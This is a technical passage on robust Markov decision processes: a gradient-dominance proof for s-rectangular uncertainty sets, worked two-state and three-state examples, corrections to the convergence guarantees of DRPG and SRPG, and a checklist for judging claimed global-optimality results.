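1. *Take convex hulls.* Replace the adversary's set of choices 𝒫_s in each state by its convex hull. The expression inside the maximum is linear in those choices, so V and Φ stay the same for every policy. The larger set can only add worst-case models, and with them gradients to average, so G can only fall. Proving dominance for the larger set is therefore enough.
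2. *All worst-case models share V.* No model gives a value above V(s) in any state. A worst-case model matches the average of V under μ, and μ is positive everywhere, so it matches V in every state.
3. *The worst-case models form a convex set that is a product over states.* A model is a worst case exactly when its transitions out of each state attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. This is one linear equation per state, and it involves only the transitions out of that state.
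4. *Every average of their gradients is the gradient under one of them.* Take worst-case models P₁, …, P_k with occupancy measures d₁, …, d_k and weights α₁, …, α_k. Let d̄(s) = Σ_i α_i d_i(s), and define

   P̄(s′|s,a) = Σ_i [α_i d_i(s)/d̄(s)] P_i(s′|s,a).

   In each state this is a weighted average of worst-case choices, with the same weights for every action, so by step 3 P̄ is a worst-case model. Because all the models share V, the action values Q̄ under P̄ satisfy d̄(s)Q̄(s,a) = Σ_i α_i d_i(s)Q_i(s,a). Also, d̄ is the occupancy measure of π under P̄. To see this, average the equations d_i(s′) = (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_i(s)π(a|s)P_i(s′|s,a) with the weights α_i. So the averaged gradient is exactly ∇J_P̄(π).
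5. *Use the single-model theorem.* Choose the average with the smallest gap. It is the gradient under some worst-case model P̄, so gradient dominance for P̄ gives

   Φ(π) − Φ(π⋆) ≤ J_P̄(π) − J_P̄(π⋆) ≤ D G(π),

   with D = 1/((1−γ) min_s μ(s)). ∎

The flawed 2024 proof treated the gap of an average as the gap of a single model. This step is valid on s-rectangular sets after taking convex hulls. In the two-state example at p = 1/2, neither P₁ nor P₂ has the average gradient, but their even mixture does.

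A second argument, using the robust Bellman equation, proves dominance with the same constant and without averaging kernels. Let m(s) be the amount by which V(s) falls after one robust Bellman update in which the planner chooses the best action probabilities π′ in each state. If the policy moves only a fraction t of the way from π to π′, one update for the new policy lowers the value at s by at least t m(s), because the maximum over the adversary's choices is convex in the action probabilities. Further updates for the new policy can't raise any value, so Φ falls by at least t Σ_s μ(s)m(s). By Sion's theorem, which applies because the set of all subgradients is convex, G(π) equals the fastest first-order decrease of Φ over all such moves, so G(π) ≥ Σ_s μ(s)m(s). The robust Bellman update shrinks errors by a factor γ, so the excess cost is at most max_s m(s)/(1−γ). Combining these two bounds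 gives dominance.

For convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément proves that if a policy isn't optimal from every starting state, changing it in just one state can lower some worst-case values without raising any. In the three-state problem, by contrast, improving the bad policy requires changing it in two states at once.

### The two examples revisited

For the two-state example, Kitamura and colleagues compute a dominance constant of 1 with all the starting probability on s₀. Full support isn't needed here because choices in s₁ make no difference. At γ = 0.9:

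| p | Excess Φ(p) − Φ(1/2) | Gap G | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.528 | 1.124 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.256 | 1.318 | 0.19 |
| 0.499 | 0.003 | 1.486 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

The formula for the ratio is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1/(2−γ), so 0.91 would be enough. Starting in either state with equal probability halves both the excess and the gap, so the ratio doesn't change, but the general theorem gives D = 20.

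In the three-state counterexample, the derivation fails at step 2. When the policy always chooses a₂, the values of s₁, s₂ and s₊ are 0.9, 0 and 1 under P₁, and 0, 0.9 and 1 under P₂. The returns are equal, but the loss comes from different states under the two models. Step 4 would also fail. To produce an even average of the two gradients, P̄ would have to be 95% P₂ in s₁ and 95% P₁ in s₂, and an adversary that must use one model throughout cannot choose such a kernel.

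If the adversary could choose between P₁ and P₂ separately in each state, the trap would disappear. Always choosing a₂ would then cost 4.79 instead of 0.505, because the adversary could send the process back to s₊ every second step. Starting in s₁, choosing a₁ on the first step only would lower the cost from 4.74 to 4.26, so the gradient would point towards the optimum. The best policy would still cost 0.1. A larger uncertainty set can be easier to optimise over, although in most problems it also makes the planner more cautious.

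### What this means for DRPG and SRPG

The global guarantees for both methods depend on an envelope bound from Wang and colleagues that is false. Lin and colleagues call this bound the key prerequisite for SRPG's global optimality. On s-rectangular sets with full support, the derivation gives a correct bound of the same form, with the constant D√(2S) plus a small term.

The orders of the two guarantees therefore still hold in this case, but the constants in the two papers don't. DRPG takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy steps to come within ε of the best memoryless policy, provided its searches meet their tolerances, and SRPG takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations to do so on convex sets. Lin and colleagues also use the bound to explain why SRPG progresses faster at the start of a run, and that explanation also works with the corrected bound.

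Nothing in this section justifies the claim about DRPG for arbitrary compact sets. The derivation also doesn't cover the inventory experiments, because their uncertainty sets aren't rectangular, and it doesn't establish the faster rate claimed for DRPMD.

### Certifying a single policy

One can often check a finished policy without relying on a convergence theorem. For an s-rectangular uncertainty set, one computes the policy's worst-case values V accurately, applies one robust Bellman update, and finds the largest decrease in V over all states. Dividing this decrease by 1−γ gives an upper bound on the policy's excess cost. In the two-state example at p = 0.499, the largest decrease is 0.0016, which gives a bound of 0.016, and the true excess is 0.003.

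If the uncertainty set links states, solving the ordinary MDP for any model P in the set gives a lower bound on Φ(π⋆), because no policy can have a worst-case return below the optimal return under P. In the three-state problem, planning for P₁ alone gives a bound of 0.1. This proves that always choosing a₁ is optimal and shows that a run stuck at 0.505 might be 0.405 above the optimum.

The lower bound can be loose. In the two-state example, both listed models give 0, although the optimum is 8.18, while their even mixture gives exactly 8.18. By the strong duality theorem that Grand-Clément proves, every convex s-rectangular set contains a model for which the bound equals the optimum. Linked sets may contain no such model, so a policy that fails this test may still be optimal.

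### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

The table assumes full support and one free probability for each state and action.

| Uncertainty set | Is every stationary policy optimal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| known kernel, any compact set of costs | yes | single worst-case kernel |
| sa-rectangular or r-rectangular kernels, known costs | yes | dominating action values |
| s-rectangular kernels, known costs | yes | derivation above |
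| any set with a charge that makes the worst case unique | yes, for the penalised objective | both conditions of Kitamura and colleagues |
| sa-rectangular kernels with several linked cost functions | no usable general guarantee unless P = NP | NP-hardness |
| finite lists or general compact sets that link states | not in general | three-state counterexample |

1. Which uncertainty sets does the theorem allow? A claim of global convergence with small steps for every compact set is false. If the set is supposed to be rectangular, look for anything that different states share, such as an unknown friction coefficient in a simulator or one parameter vector for the whole adversary. Linked cost functions count too.

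2. Does the starting distribution cover every state, and how does the bound depend on its smallest entry? With 1,000 equally likely states and γ = 0.99, D is 100,000. A gap of 0.001 then certifies nothing, since no return exceeds 100.

3. Which policies does the proof cover? These proofs need to change the action probabilities in one state without affecting the others, and a neural network shares its weights across states. Sharing can create traps even with no adversary. If the policy in the three-state problem must use a₁ with the same probability in s₁ and s₂, its return under P₁ alone first rises and then falls as that probability grows from 0 to 1. So always choosing a₂ is a bad local minimum with a single known model.

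Theorems for general policies replace the tabular assumption with others. Satheesh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for S- and Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with General Parameterization*, update the model against a policy that responds optimally to it, and prove a sample bound of order 1/ε⁵ for s-rectangular sets. They assume a unique optimal policy and a Fisher information matrix bounded away from zero, so every change in the parameters must noticeably change the action probabilities. ReLU networks violate the Fisher assumption, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Whether policies with memory are allowed also matters, since they can beat every memoryless policy on non-convex s-rectangular sets.

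4. How accurate must the worst-case model be, and can the program achieve that? If a search returns a model P within δ of the worst case, and π has stationarity gap G_P under P alone, then π is within δ + D G_P of the optimum on any uncertainty set. But a computed δ is trustworthy only if the search has a guarantee. On general non-rectangular sets, the method of Li and colleagues that finds the global worst case is inefficient, and a local search may report a return so far below the worst case that a bad policy looks nearly optimal.
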